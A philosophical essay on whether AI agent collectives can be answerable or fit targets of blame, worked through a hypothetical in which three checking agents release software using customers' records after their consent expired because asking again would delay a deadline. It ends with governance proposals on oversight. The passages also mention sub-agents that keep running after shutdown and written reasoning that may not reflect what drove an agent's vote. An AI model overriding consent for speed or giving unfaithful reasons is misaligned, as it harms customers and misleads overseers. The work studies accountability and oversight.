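In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP south of New Orleans, killed eleven workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil flowed from the well over 87 days. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that everyone in New Orleans, where he lived, was angry, but it was hard to say where BP was or what to direct the anger at. People boycotted BP petrol stations, which the company had sold years before, so the boycott hurt small independent businesses. The anger soon faded for lack of an outlet.

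He thinks the episode reveals a paradox. BP seems blameworthy, since a corporation that forms judgments and acts on them as List and Pettit describe is an agent that can do wrong. Yet when we try to be angry with BP itself, there seems to be nothing to be angry with. If BP isn't a possible target of blame, it is hard to see how it could be blameworthy.

BP pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and to lying, and its criminal and civil payments came to more than $42 billion. Shoemaker sets this legal responsibility aside, regarding it as quite different from the kind people have in their dealings with one another. So his conclusion that angry blame doesn't fit a corporation is not an argument against fining one.

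Often the paradox doesn't arise, because people are really angry with the chief executive or with whoever ignored the warnings. Shoemaker is interested in what he calls the pure case, where the corporation's procedure produces a wrongful decision that no member endorsed and no member is blameworthy for. The release with three requirements, which A, B and C all opposed, would be a pure case if their mistakes about the evidence were excusable. Pure cases may be more common among AI collectives than among corporations. If no AI member is ever blameworthy for anything, every wrongful act by a group like this one is a pure case, unless the people who built or ran it are to blame.

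### What anger wants

McKenna argued that corporations lack the emotional capacities that blame requires, and Björnsson and Hess replied that corporate equivalents of guilt and indignation can serve the same function. Shoemaker grants the point about guilt but looks for something that blame demands and no corporate equivalent could supply. He looks at the end of the blaming process, when the victim forgives the wrongdoer and gives up her anger.

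Suppose you promised to help me move house and didn't turn up. Psychologists have found that I am more likely to forgive you if you admit fault, apologise, compensate me or resolve to keep your promises in future. But sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of forgiveness. The other responses matter mainly as signs of remorse, and if I discovered that you had apologised only to placate me, I would probably take my forgiveness back.

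He distinguishes remorse from guilt by what each prepares a person to do. Guilt moves her to repair the damage, while remorse makes her go over what she did again and again, painfully. He thinks it hurts now, though it didn't when she acted, because she now sees the loss through the victim's eyes. He doesn't mind if someone counts this brooding as part of guilt, because his argument depends only on the experience, not on what it is called.

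The argument is that when we are angry at a wrongdoer, we demand that he see and feel what he did from the victim's point of view. We can sensibly demand this only of an agent that is capable of it, and a corporation isn't. Björnsson and Hess identify something else that serves the same function as the feeling, but this doesn't answer the argument, because an angry person wants the acknowledgement for its own sake.

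This version of the theory requires more than Shoemaker's earlier summaries seemed to. Under those summaries, an agent might have qualified by coming to see another person's interests as reasons. Now it must also be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to that person. B may write very perceptively about people who have fled violent partners, but it doesn't qualify unless it feels something for them.

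The argument is weakest where it moves from what satisfies anger to what makes anger fitting. Talbert's objection that we can be angry with the dead, who will never acknowledge anything, applies here too. The psychological evidence may also be less general than the argument needs. If the studies are of people forgiving people, they show what we look for in creatures that can feel remorse, and we might look for something else in creatures that can't.

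### Protest and anger

The paradox depends on the assumption that there is only one kind of responsible agency, with one set of capacities, so that whoever is blameworthy must also be a possible target of blame. Shoemaker calls this monism. A monist can escape the paradox only by adjusting the conditions for being blameworthy, or those for being a possible target of blame, until the two match. The most promising way to do this is to say that blame is essentially protest.

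Suppose an enslaved man in seventeenth-century America angrily blames his slaveholder, who is merely amused. The blame is clearly apt, even though the slaveholder will not take it seriously. According to the protest theory, it is apt because the enslaved man is standing up for himself and repudiating the way he has been treated, whether or not the slaveholder understands. If blame is only protest, then BP is a fitting target, because protest demands a change in conduct and BP can change what it does.

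Shoemaker agrees that protest is sometimes a form of blame but denies that it is the whole of blame. Sister Helen Prejean holds candlelight vigils outside prisons to protest against executions, but she isn't blaming anyone. Parents protest when a small child behaves badly, usually without blaming the child. You can also blame without protesting, as when someone who loves you simply gave in to temptation. That person has always accepted that you matter, so they have made no false claim about your standing for you to protest. Finally, suppose the enslaved man's anger had shaken the slaveholder out of his complacency and made him see, with horror, what he had done. Surely the blame would then have achieved something fuller than protest.

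The vigils and the parents show only that some protest isn't blame, and a protest theorist can accept this by saying that blame is one kind of protest. She can also agree that it would be wonderful if the slaveholder understood, since we can hope for his understanding even if blame doesn't require it. The loved one who gave in is the hardest case for her. Her best reply is that he treated you as if you mattered less, whatever he believes, and that you are protesting against what he did. That is plausible if he broke a promise to you, but less so if he only ate the last of the biscuits.

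Shoemaker concludes that there are several kinds of blame, which match several kinds of responsibility. He considers corporations answerable because they can assess reasons, make decisions and carry them out, or at least do things that are functionally and morally equivalent. Disapproval, approval and protest can therefore be fitting responses to them, but anger is not, because corporations aren't accountable. He thinks attributability is more complicated. Corporations have lasting commitments but lack the emotional side of caring, so their conduct may be only somewhat attributable to them.

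Shoemaker even thinks that a corporation could undergo an equivalent of regret, the emotion he pairs with answerability. Someone who regrets their own decision judges it to be poor and becomes ready to change the policy behind it. A corporation can do both without feeling pain. The standing collective did much the same when it withdrew its reason about delay and resolved to refuse the next expired consent. Shoemaker therefore holds that corporations can be answerable but not accountable, because only the emotions that go with accountability require feeling.

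His title is a little stronger than his conclusion. He thinks corporations are "unblamable" only in the sense that angry blame doesn't fit them, since he regards protest as a genuine form of blame. If he is right, the conclusion of the numbered argument should be that a collective could be answerable without being a fit target of *angry* blame, though the customers could still blame it by protesting.

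### Sincerity

Björnsson put an objection to Shoemaker in correspondence. In his example, BP replies personally to everyone who wrote to it in anger. It has brought in independent experts, admits that it neglected safety, will repair what it can, and meets regularly to review what it should have done differently. It isn't doing this just to placate people. If all this would lead us to give up our anger towards a human being, Björnsson asks, what could the feeling of remorse add?

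Shoemaker replies that BP has offered only decisions and actions, which in human beings are signs of what an angry person wants. BP has met the demands of protest, so the protesters can stop. If I doubted that a person's apology was sincere, a fact would settle the question, but in the pure case there is nothing further to discover about BP's apology, because BP has no emotions for it to express or disguise.

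This seems too strong even for corporations. If a board formally adopted a plan to apologise because apologising is cheaper than a lawsuit, the apology would be insincere, and the plan would be the corporation's own. An AI collective may leave even more evidence. If its members' reasoning showed them agreeing that a contrite letter would stop the customer from complaining to a regulator, that would settle her doubts about the letter's sincerity. The evidence couldn't show whether the collective felt anything, so the dispute is over whether she needs to know that or only whether the collective meant what it wrote.

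Shoemaker partly concedes the point, crediting the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun. Perhaps anger demands sincerity, and remorse is just the human way of signalling it. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions work as commitment devices. They work against our short-term interests, which persuades other people that we are committed to shared norms. A corporation might install its own device, a response that follows automatically when it does wrong, whatever the effect on its profits. The response would have to hurt the corporation enough in the short term to convince us, and the corporation couldn't treat it as a fine or a cost of doing business. A corporation with such a device could be accountable to some extent. Shoemaker doesn't think any existing corporation qualifies, but suggests that we may have an obligation to make them qualify.

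Something like this would be easy to build into the standing collective. Its charter could say that whenever the members find that a release wronged someone, the software suspends their authority for a month and reopens every decision that relied on the same reason. But the company would bear most of the burden, and if it could also switch the rule off, the rule would show the company's commitment more than the collective's. Emotions are persuasive partly because people can't turn them off at will. The collective would have a better claim to the commitment if its members had adopted the rule themselves and nobody could quietly repeal it. So on Shoemaker's view, an answerable collective that isn't an appropriate target of anger might become one if it were redesigned.

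### The lorry driver

Maximilian Kiener separates answering from blame without relying on any claim about feelings. He starts from a case that the philosopher Bernard Williams made famous. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. According to Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, the driver isn't to blame but owes the child's parents an answer. He calls this strict moral answerability, and he holds that two things are together sufficient for it:

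- The person caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
- The person had an obligation, beforehand, to guard against that type of harm.

Anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. Suppose a driver fulfills it and hits a child anyway. He should tell the parents what happened from his point of view, explain the care he took, and assure them that he takes their child's life seriously. If everyone knows that he wasn't at fault, a few words may be enough, but the parents are entitled to hear them from him even if the police have already told them everything.

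Kiener builds his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have promised to take my children to the beach today and can't, my reason for taking them becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least saying sorry. Kiener extends this to someone who did everything he should have but still failed to prevent the harm. For the driver, the next best thing is to answer the parents, because shrugging and saying that the accident had nothing to do with him would add an insult to their loss. Kiener presents this as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Gardner had drawn a similar lesson about morality in general in *Strict Liability in Private Law*. Once we recognise that acting can leave someone morally bound to offer a justification or an excuse, he thinks it is hard to deny that blameless actions can have unwelcome moral consequences.

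Smith and Shoemaker wouldn't call the driver answerable for the death, because it reflects no judgment of his. Kiener disagrees, and in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) he responds to the charge that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. But the two sides may be discussing different things, so both could be right. Smith asks whether it makes sense to demand that someone justify what she did. Kiener asks what a person owes to those he has harmed, and his idea of an answer includes acknowledgement and reassurance as well as justification.

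In the release decision, B is in the driver's position. B's honest yes on the tests helped get the software released, although B voted against the authorisation. If B had an obligation to guard against misuse of the customers' records, B owes them an answer in Kiener's sense, even if the answer is only that it objected and lost the vote. The whole collective would be in the same position if the database had wrongly listed the customers' consent as current.

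The argument may not extend to an agent that can *never* be a fit target of blame. The driver is blameless in this case, but he is the sort of agent we can blame, and Kiener relies on this. He says that a driver who refused to answer would be open to blame for the refusal, and he grounds the duty to answer in our status as moral and rational agents. If a collective could never be a fit target of blame, it could not be open to blame for refusing to answer, and its supposed duty to answer would seem rather empty.

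The obligation in Kiener's condition must be a moral one, which binds the agent and which the agent can understand. A smoke alarm has the job of guarding against fire, but nobody thinks it owes the family an answer if it short-circuits and burns the house down. An agent with moral obligations can presumably violate them, and many philosophers would say that violating one without an excuse is what makes an agent blameworthy. Any collective that fully met Kiener's condition would then also be open to blame for its unexcused violations.

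Someone could avoid this by adding Shoemaker's view that a corporation's breach of obligation merits protest and disapproval but not anger. So Kiener's case independently supports the idea that one can owe an answer without being at fault, but it can't by itself establish that something not open to blame can owe an answer, and he doesn't claim that it does. Everyone he counts as answerable for a self-driving car's accident is human, including engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users. There may be so many of them that we face "responsibility abundance", where we can't hold everyone answerable and it would be unfair to single out a few. He develops this argument further in his book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025).

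### An answer with nothing at stake

One objection to the numbered argument is that an agent nobody can blame has nothing to lose by giving a bad answer, so its answers are only reports. Kiener himself distinguishes a person who answers for something from an eyewitness, who gives a detached account of what happened. Pettit explains why having something to lose might matter. If I avow an intention, rather than just report it, I face a penalty if I don't act on it, and that risk gives other people reason to believe me. According to the objection, a collective that risks nothing by what it says gives the customer no reason to treat its words as more than a forecast.

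Pettit wouldn't accept that an agent could answer for itself and be exempt from blame. He thinks an agent that can speak for itself and keep to what it says is already fit to be held responsible. He considers a corporation that tries to escape responsibility by announcing that it can't make judgments about right and wrong. To say this sincerely, it would need the concepts of right and wrong, and so would have the ability it disclaims. This argument works less well against language models, since a model can produce the sentence "I can't make moral judgments" simply because its developers trained it to.

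Blame isn't the only penalty for breaking one's word. Pettit also mentions approval, reliance and cooperation, which people can withhold. If the collective promises to get fresh consent and then doesn't, customers can stop sharing their records and the company can stop letting it approve releases. The collective may not mind, but the customer only needs to know that its later votes will follow from what it tells her, and she can check this. People don't always need a stake to answer for what they did, either. A dying man who explains to his brother why he cut him out of his will has nothing left to lose. He is still telling his brother which reasons he acted on and whether he stands by them, not reporting as an eyewitness.

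The objector could say that the dying man has a stake, because he cares what his brother thinks of him. This may be why deathbed explanations move us. But his explanation would still be an answer without that stake, which only adds to its value. The objection is much stronger against the temporary collective, which has no later votes that could confirm what it said.

### Rejecting an answer

Another objection is that answerability may not be separable from openness to blame. If the customer tells the collective that avoiding delay was a terrible reason for using her records, she seems to be blaming it already. And if nobody may criticise the collective, there seems to be no point in asking it to answer.

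We often reject a reason without blaming anyone. An appeal court may find a lower court's reasoning wrong and send the case back without suggesting that the judges did anything blameworthy. Some of the customer's objections could be like this. If A had misread an ambiguous clause in the contract, she could point out the mistake without blaming A.

The customer's complaint about delay is different, because she morally disapproves of how little weight the collective gave to her say over her own records. Smith would place this disapproval on the same scale as resentment, and would say that if the customer may disapprove, she may in principle also resent. Shoemaker would agree that the disapproval is a form of blame but deny that it is on the same scale as anger. Either way, defenders of the numbered argument can't say that an answerable collective is immune from moral criticism, because anyone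 who may question its reasons may also conclude that they were bad.

If Shoemaker is right, the customer should stop protesting when the practice really changes, since the motives behind the change don't matter to protest. She has no reason to wait for remorse and nothing to forgive in the sense that interests him. On Smith's view, she could fittingly feel everything she would feel towards a careless clerk. Piovarchy agrees with Shoemaker that protest is appropriate but denies that any fuller kind of blame is missing.

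### Whether there is any point

The legal philosopher John Hasnas thinks debates like this one are a waste of time. *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* (Hasnas 2010) draws on a 1935 article in which Cohen ridiculed a New York court. The court had to decide whether people could sue a Pennsylvania corporation in New York, and it asked where the corporation *was* instead of considering the hardship to either side. Cohen compared this to asking how many angels can stand on the point of a needle. Hasnas thinks philosophers do the same when they ask whether corporations have intentions.

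Hasnas thinks the only practical effect of holding corporations morally responsible would be to authorise punishing them as collective entities. He considers this ethically pernicious if it is the aim, and otherwise thinks that calling a corporation responsible is harmless but makes no difference. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, ranked its traders by the money they brought in and dismissed those in the bottom 10 to 15 per cent. Hasnas accepts that Enron was morally responsible for the dishonesty this encouraged, as long as we mean only that it had bad arrangements. *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility*, an article with the same thesis, calls the whole debate "virtually pointless".

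Asking a collective for its reasons can change how it acts, even if it is not open to sanctions. Hasnas overlooks this possibility, so such a collective falls into his category of the harmless and useless. If the company only retrains the three agents to refuse expired consent, the collective might still put speed above the customers' wishes and pass records to a contractor without notice, because notice takes a day. If the customer's question reveals this preference and her objection changes it, both practices may change.

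Hasnas could reply that an engineer might have learned all this by reading the log, with no talk of responsibility. The log could reveal the reason, but putting an objection to the collective and expecting its members to reconsider goes further, because it treats them as able to respond. Experiments would be needed to show how much this adds in practice.

The objection doesn't show that any of the four premises is false. Something isn't a fit target of blame just because blaming it is useful, and by the same reasoning, an agent can be answerable even if its answer is useless. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* also separates whether an agent is responsible from whether we should attribute responsibility to it. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that Pettit has shown that corporations can bear moral responsibility, but argues that we still shouldn't attribute it to them,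 because doing so achieves nothing useful that we couldn't achieve otherwise and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

Hasnas also objects that a corporation isn't a thing at all. He takes "Enron", like "the White House", to be a convenient noun for a changing network of people. He allows that we can sensibly ask whether a computer is morally responsible, because a computer is a thing. The standing collective is hard to classify on this test. It is a changing network of programs, much as Enron is a changing network of people, but the company running it could put all three members and the log on one machine, which would make it more like the computer. It would be odd if we could sensibly ask whether the collective is responsible only after the company had moved the software onto one machine.

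The more serious practical worry is that someone may exploit the idea of an answerable collective. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) don't deny that corporations might be moral agents, but they argue that people have largely abused the idea to advance their own agendas. A company could do the same by referring angry customers to a collective that answers every letter but has no money to compensate anyone.

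### Blame without answers

Smith's theory implies that a collective cannot be open to blame without being answerable, because she thinks something is open to blame only if it makes sense to ask it for a justification. Shoemaker's theory allows this combination, because he thinks the three kinds of responsibility are radically independent. His 2019 example of it is again people with a mild intellectual disability.

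An AI collective like this would have to feel other people's losses as its own but be bad at weighing reasons. An example would be a group of companion robots that are truly distressed when a child cries but can't say why they chose one way of comforting her over another. Today's language-model agents are more or less the opposite. They give reasons fluently, but we can only speculate about whether they have feelings.

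Other cases are easily mistaken for blame without answerability. The simulated countries in the pollution experiment had no reasons to give, but they weren't fit targets of blame either. The law sometimes makes people pay compensation without asking why they acted as they did, but this liability implies no blame. The temporary collective may attract a lot of anger after its deletion, when it can't reply to anyone. This doesn't make it blameable but unanswerable, because for Smith and Piovarchy what matters is whether it made a judgment about the customers when it voted.

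### What each theory implies for the release

The table covers the standing collective and assumes, as its log records, that the members accepted expired consent because asking again would delay the release.

| Theory | Is the collective answerable? | Is it a fit target of blame? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified account (Smith) | Yes, if the reason in the log was its own judgment | Yes, on the same condition | Evidence that the votes reflected no judgment about reasons |
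| Three independent relations (Shoemaker) | Yes | Protest and disapproval fit, but anger doesn't | Feelings, or a costly commitment device |
| Blame as protest (Piovarchy) | Yes | Yes | An excuse, such as a database error |
| Conversable agents (Pettit) | Yes, if it can avow its reasons and keep to them | Yes | An excuse, or a failure to keep to its avowals |
| Equivalents of guilt (Björnsson and Hess) | Yes | Yes, if some state of the collective does the work of guilt | Evidence that it makes amends only under supervision |
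| Moral emotions required (McKenna, Thompson) | It may state reasons, but this doesn't make it morally responsible | No | For McKenna, emotional understanding; for Thompson, an ability to care about people |
| Strict answerability (Kiener) | Yes, if it had a moral obligation to protect the records, even if it was faultless | This remains open until the answer reveals a fault | Evidence that it had only an assigned task and no obligation |
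| Practical test (Hasnas) | We may say so, but it makes no difference | Not if blame means punishing the collective | A use for answers that nothing else could serve |
| Scepticism about models' reasons (Keshet) | No | No | A model that can bear commitments and regard acts as its own |

Only Shoemaker's theory directly implies that the collective is answerable but, as things stand, not an appropriate target of anger. Kiener's implies that the collective can owe an answer for a particular release without being to blame for it. The other theories that count the collective as answerable also count it as open to blame, at least if it meets their further conditions.

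The temporary collective does worse in almost every row. It made no avowals, has no commitment device, and left no record of its reasons. Kiener's condition might still apply to it, because it caused the harm. But even if the three agents had an obligation to protect the records, the script has deleted them, and the customers will have to get the answer they are owed from someone else.

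## What the three relations mean for human oversight

The company still has to decide what to do with the three checking agents, whoever answers the customer. The managers and regulators who make such decisions often insist that AI systems be "accountable", but they usually mean something different by the word than Shoemaker does.

### Accountability in governance

Political scientists and scholars of public administration do not agree on a definition of accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations whose author counted 113 conceptions of it. Most of the definitions the paper surveys, though, describe a relationship between someone who has to explain himself and someone who may judge the explanation. Mark Bovens, for example, treats accountability as an arrangement through which one party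 can hold another to account. Staffan Lindberg's account suggests that the right to do this comes from delegating power. If a council gives an official the power to make certain decisions, it may require him to justify them, and it may sanction him if he can't, for example by taking the power back.

Cranefield and Oren borrow a description of the accountability process from Thomas Schillemans. An official reports what he did, and a council questions him, debates his answers, reaches a judgment and decides whether to impose a sanction. In a severe version from ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. An official who lost could be tried and then exiled or executed.

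Accountability in this governance sense therefore combines answering with enforcement. Jonathan Fox calls accountability "soft" if an institution has to produce answers, and "hard" only if someone can also sanction it or make it pay compensation.

An agent can be accountable in the governance sense without being accountable in Shoemaker's sense, or the other way around. Even if the books are perfect, an auditor calls a treasurer to account every spring, without resenting him. If a man reveals a friend's secret, she can fittingly be angry with him, although he doesn't report to her and she has no power over him. So a company may truthfully describe its AI collective as "accountable" because the collective submits its decisions for review and a manager can shut it down, even if nobody could fittingly be angry with it.

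Soft accountability also differs slightly from answerability. An agent is answerable if it makes sense to ask for its reasons, and softly accountable if somebody can actually obtain them. For example, the customer's question to the collective made sense before the company had any procedure for passing it on.

"Attributability" also has a governance sense. Cranefield and Oren report that Melvin Dubnick uses the term for cases where an employer holds a worker to account for conduct outside work because it raises questions about her character. This use is fairly close to Watson's idea.

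### What each relation permits

An overseer doesn't need any of the three relations in order to stop a harmful system. The relations matter to what she does next.

| If the collective is | The overseer has grounds to | In the release case | She still has no grounds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable for the act | Correct or restrict the collective rather than one member | Change the charter and reopen the nine precedents on expired consent | Assume that A would be lenient in another group |
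| Answerable for it | Demand reasons, contest them, and make permission depend on the answer | Ask why old consent was good enough and put the customer's objection to a vote | Make the collective suffer for a bad answer |
| Accountable for it, in Shoemaker's sense | Blame the collective, and penalise it if that is also fair | Keep it suspended after the danger has passed | Excuse the people who built and ran it |

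She can use attributability to work out what to change and where else to look for the same fault. If the leniency about consent belongs to the collective, replacing A won't fix it, and any other group that started from the same charter and log may have it too. If the leniency came from the underlying model, every team that runs on that model may have it, including teams whose logs show no problems.

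Answerability gives the overseer more to do. She can ask for the collective's reasons and argue with them, but if she would never accept any answer, she is only making the collective produce text. She has to be prepared to lose the argument, perhaps because she overlooked a grace period that the consent form allowed.

An overseer may also make the collective's authority depend on what it tells her. A hospital may let a new surgeon operate alone only after she has explained her decisions to a senior colleague for some months, and this is not a punishment. On Lindberg's account, handing over power gives someone a right to ask how it is used. The company gave the collective the power to approve releases, so the company can reasonably require it to show how it uses that power. The customer handed over no such power, but she can ask because the decision concerned her records.

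If the collective isn't accountable in Shoemaker's sense, the company can justify penalties only as prevention or repair. The length of a suspension then depends on the remaining risk, however bad the release was. A second group with the same charter and log may get the same restriction even though it has never harmed anyone. Some customers will find this hard to accept.

The customers may still have a lot to claim. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that people expect when a public service fails them. The provider can correct the error, pay compensation, guarantee that it won't happen again, or sanction those responsible. Only a sanction requires that someone did wrong. For example, a tribunal may find that a building contractor followed every safety rule and still tell it to adopt new ones. After the release, the company can correct the error, compensate the customers and act to prevent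 a repeat without deciding whether the collective deserves a sanction.

Anyone who wants to blame someone for the release has to look among the people involved, and may find no one at fault. The premise vote may have been a sensible choice, and the managers may have checked the log as carefully as anyone could expect. In that case the customers, like people hurt in an accident, have a claim to repair but no one to resent.

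### The release, from discovery to decision

Suppose the company gives the customer's complaint to its release manager, who assumes that the collective may be answerable but isn't a fit target of anger.

She first stops the harm by withdrawing the software and suspending the collective's authority to approve anything else. The suspension has to reach any agents that the collective has started. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, warn that sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that launched them.

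Then she preserves the evidence. Cranefield and Oren think an agent that may have to give an account should record the relevant facts at each decision point, the options it considered, its justifications and the results. For the release, that means the consent database at the time of the vote, the three ballots with the reasons written before them, the earlier log entries the members read, and the exact versions of the models. The database is urgent because a colleague may already be correcting it. She also keeps the product manager's message asking for the release by Friday, which a log covering only tests and consent would have missed. Cranefield and Oren acknowledge that the two sides of an inquiry may disagree about what is relevant. She doesn't copy the customers' records into the file, because they never agreed to that use either.

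Next she finds out whose practice it was. The engineers rerun the nine earlier cases with different members, and also without the log. If the leniency persists whichever members are used but disappears without the log, the practice is the collective's, and she has to correct the charter and the log.

Now she asks for reasons, and not only from the collective.

- The collective has to explain why old consent was good enough when old test results were not. She also asks why it never proposed leaving these customers out of the release.
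- The person who designed the ballot has to explain why it contained no question about the customers.
- The managers who received the log have to tell her whether they read the nine entries. If they did, why did they let the practice continue? If they didn't, whose job was it?
- The product manager has to explain what would have happened if the release had slipped to Monday.
- The developer of the underlying model has to tell her whether the model tends to give way to deadlines, and whether anyone there knew.

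She would be wise to collect the human answers before anyone reads the collective's answers. Otherwise, a manager who never opened the log could present the collective's reasoning as his own all along.

The members then vote on the customer's objection. Suppose they withdraw the old reason and resolve to ask customers again whenever consent has lapsed. The release manager doesn't rely on the resolution alone, so the engineers test the collective on new cases in which asking takes a day or a manager is pressing for an answer. They also include cases where customers renewed their consent yesterday, so that a collective that refuses everything will fail.

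She has the company build a check into the release software that blocks any record without current consent, whatever the vote. This follows the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework recommends limits enforced by the system rather than instructions, which an agent may ignore or forget. She also has the company add a question about customers to the ballot and let any member stop a release to raise a new objection.

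The collective regains authority in stages. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, divided the work of an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request for how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include putting software into live use.

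By Dayos's standard, the company should never have let three agents release software that handles customer records. So the release manager lets the collective recommend such releases but approves them herself. The suspension has no fixed length. Once the software check is in place and the collective passes its tests, it may again release products that hold no personal data, as long as its votes keep matching the reasons it gives. If it keeps failing the tests, the company may have to scrap the charter and log and start again. That would end this collective, but for the same preventive reason as the suspension.

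The people have more left to answer for. The company has to tell the affected customers, undo what it can and pay what the law requires. A named person should write to the customer who complained and explain why the company let the collective decide, quoting the collective's reason and attributing it to the collective. The release manager may owe her an explanation too, even if not at fault, as Kiener's lorry driver owes one to the child's parents.

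Whether anyone deserves blame depends on the answers. The customer can fairly be angry at a manager who read nine entries about expired consent and ignored them. The designer of the ballot may not deserve that anger if he asked the privacy team to check it and they approved it. The customer may have reason to be angry at the developer if it knew that the model gave in to deadlines but didn't tell its clients. IMDA advises companies to specify in their contracts which obligations fall on outside suppliers, and this company would learn on Monday whether its contract did so.

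With the temporary collective, the release manager could still withdraw the software and question the people. But she would have no ballots to read, no collective to question and nothing to correct except the script. To avoid this, she has to act beforehand, perhaps by barring any collective that deletes its records from approving releases that involve customer data.

The sequence also assumes that the company runs all three agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. If B belonged to a supplier, the company could cut off B's access but couldn't inspect B's records or rerun its model unless the supplier had agreed. If the three agents had met on the open internet and nobody knew who owned them, there might be no one the release manager could compel to reply.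 The customer's question would still make sense, but she would have no way of getting an answer.

### What current proposals ask for

Cranefield and Oren ask the most of AI agents. They want agents to be able to give accounts, demand them from one another, and learn from the process. In their invented example, a robot carrying medical supplies after an earthquake gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, meets an unmapped obstacle, and arrives hours late while the wounded get worse. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that it has a rule against doing so unless its map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and orders the survey drones to fly more often, postponing their maintenance. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the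 operator never consulted a maintenance technician.

Cranefield and Oren treat the power to sanction as part of accountability, and they expect rational agents to work harder at goals if they may be penalized for failing. But nobody in the story punishes a robot. Every outcome is a repair or a new rule, so the story requires only agents that can explain themselves and people with the authority to change things. The story also shows an inquiry moving up from the robots to the human who supervised them, as the release manager's inquiry does.

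Reid and colleagues ask the least. They argue that organisations must govern the whole system because failures in a group of agents often can't be traced to any one member. Attributability would recommend the same. But they define attribution as assigning causal responsibility, and they say that words like "planning" describe patterns of behaviour and don't imply moral agency, so they aren't claiming that the system has commitments of its own. They want organisations to name a responsible party who is answerable for each agent's actions and for the limits on it.

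One discussion of whether an organisation could assess an AI agent as it assesses an apprentice, by building up evidence over time, includes the claim that an AI "is not sanctionable and cannot be held answerable for its actions". The two parts of this claim need different support. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability don't deter them. This is a good reason to think that sanctions won't work, but not that an agent can't explain a decision or give up a bad reason for it. If "held answerable" means facing consequences, the two parts are nearly the same and may both be true. If it means what Smith means, the second part needs an argument like Keshet's, that language models can't act for reasons at all.

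In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to treating a group of agents as a firm. They consider the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a network of more limited agents. Harm from such a network may have no single author. They observe that corporate law already deals with this problem by assigning liability to the firm, a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, rather than to its employees. They take this to suggest that similar legal and technical structures could work for groups of AI agents.

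The comparison supports legal liability, which a firm can bear whether or not anyone could fittingly resent it. But a firm can pay because it owns assets. Tomašev and colleagues propose a partial substitute in which agents must deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent was malicious or negligent, the stake goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. For the three checking agents, the company would presumably have to supply the money, so the stake would compensate customers and serve as a warning to the company.

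The stake also shouldn't be the customers' only protection. If the database had wrongly listed their consent as current, the overseer might find no negligence, but the customers would have suffered the same harm. Tomašev and colleagues also propose insurance, partly because it is hard to establish who is responsible for a collective decision, so insurance would fit that case better.

Another of their proposals comes closer to attributability. They want markets for AI agents to keep reputation scores based on how trustworthy each agent has been, and to exclude agents that breach trust. Such a score treats past conduct as evidence about the agent itself. But the score can be accurate even if the conduct came entirely from the model or the owner, and a buyer may not care which.

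Singapore launched the first version of its framework in January 2026 and has since revised it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, emphasises that humans are "ultimately accountable". Following the framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA asks companies to divide responsibilities among named teams, require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and give users enough information to hold the organisation to account. The framework uses accountability in the governance sense and applies it only to people and organisations.

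IMDA does take some interest in agents' reasons. It suggests that developers have an agent summarise its understanding of a task and log its plan and reasoning, so that the user can check them and correct the agent before it acts. But this process would not have passed the customer's objection to the collective after the release.

| Proposal | What it asks of the AI agents | What it asks of people | What this amounts to |
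|---|---|---|---|
| Cranefield and Oren | Keep records, explain decisions, question one another, accept remedies and sanctions | Hold agents to account, and be open to the same inquiry | Answerability with enforcement |
| Reid and colleagues | Nothing in their own right, though organisations must be able to trace, test and stop them | A responsible party answers for each agent | Causal attribution for the agents, answerability for people |
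| Tomašev and colleagues | Have a fixed identity, put up a stake, earn a reputation | The owner's legal identity stands behind each agent | Legal liability and deterrence, with a little attributability |
| IMDA | Log plans and reasoning, and wait for approval at set points | Deployers and overseers remain accountable | Accountability in the governance sense, for people only |

None of the four proposals depends on an AI collective being a fit target of anger. A sceptic about blaming machines could accept all of them, though perhaps Cranefield and Oren's sanctions only as a deterrent. The proposals differ on whether to ask the agents for reasons.

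### Trusting the answers too much

An overseer who does ask for reasons may come to trust a misleading answer, because a model's written reasons don't always match what drove its vote. IMDA warns that chains of thought may not faithfully explain what an agent did. Overwork makes this worse. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view, and others who approve things by reflex after too many requests. If the collective sends the release manager forty recommendations a day, each with a thoughtful paragraph about the customers' consent, she may be reading only the first line of each by the second week.

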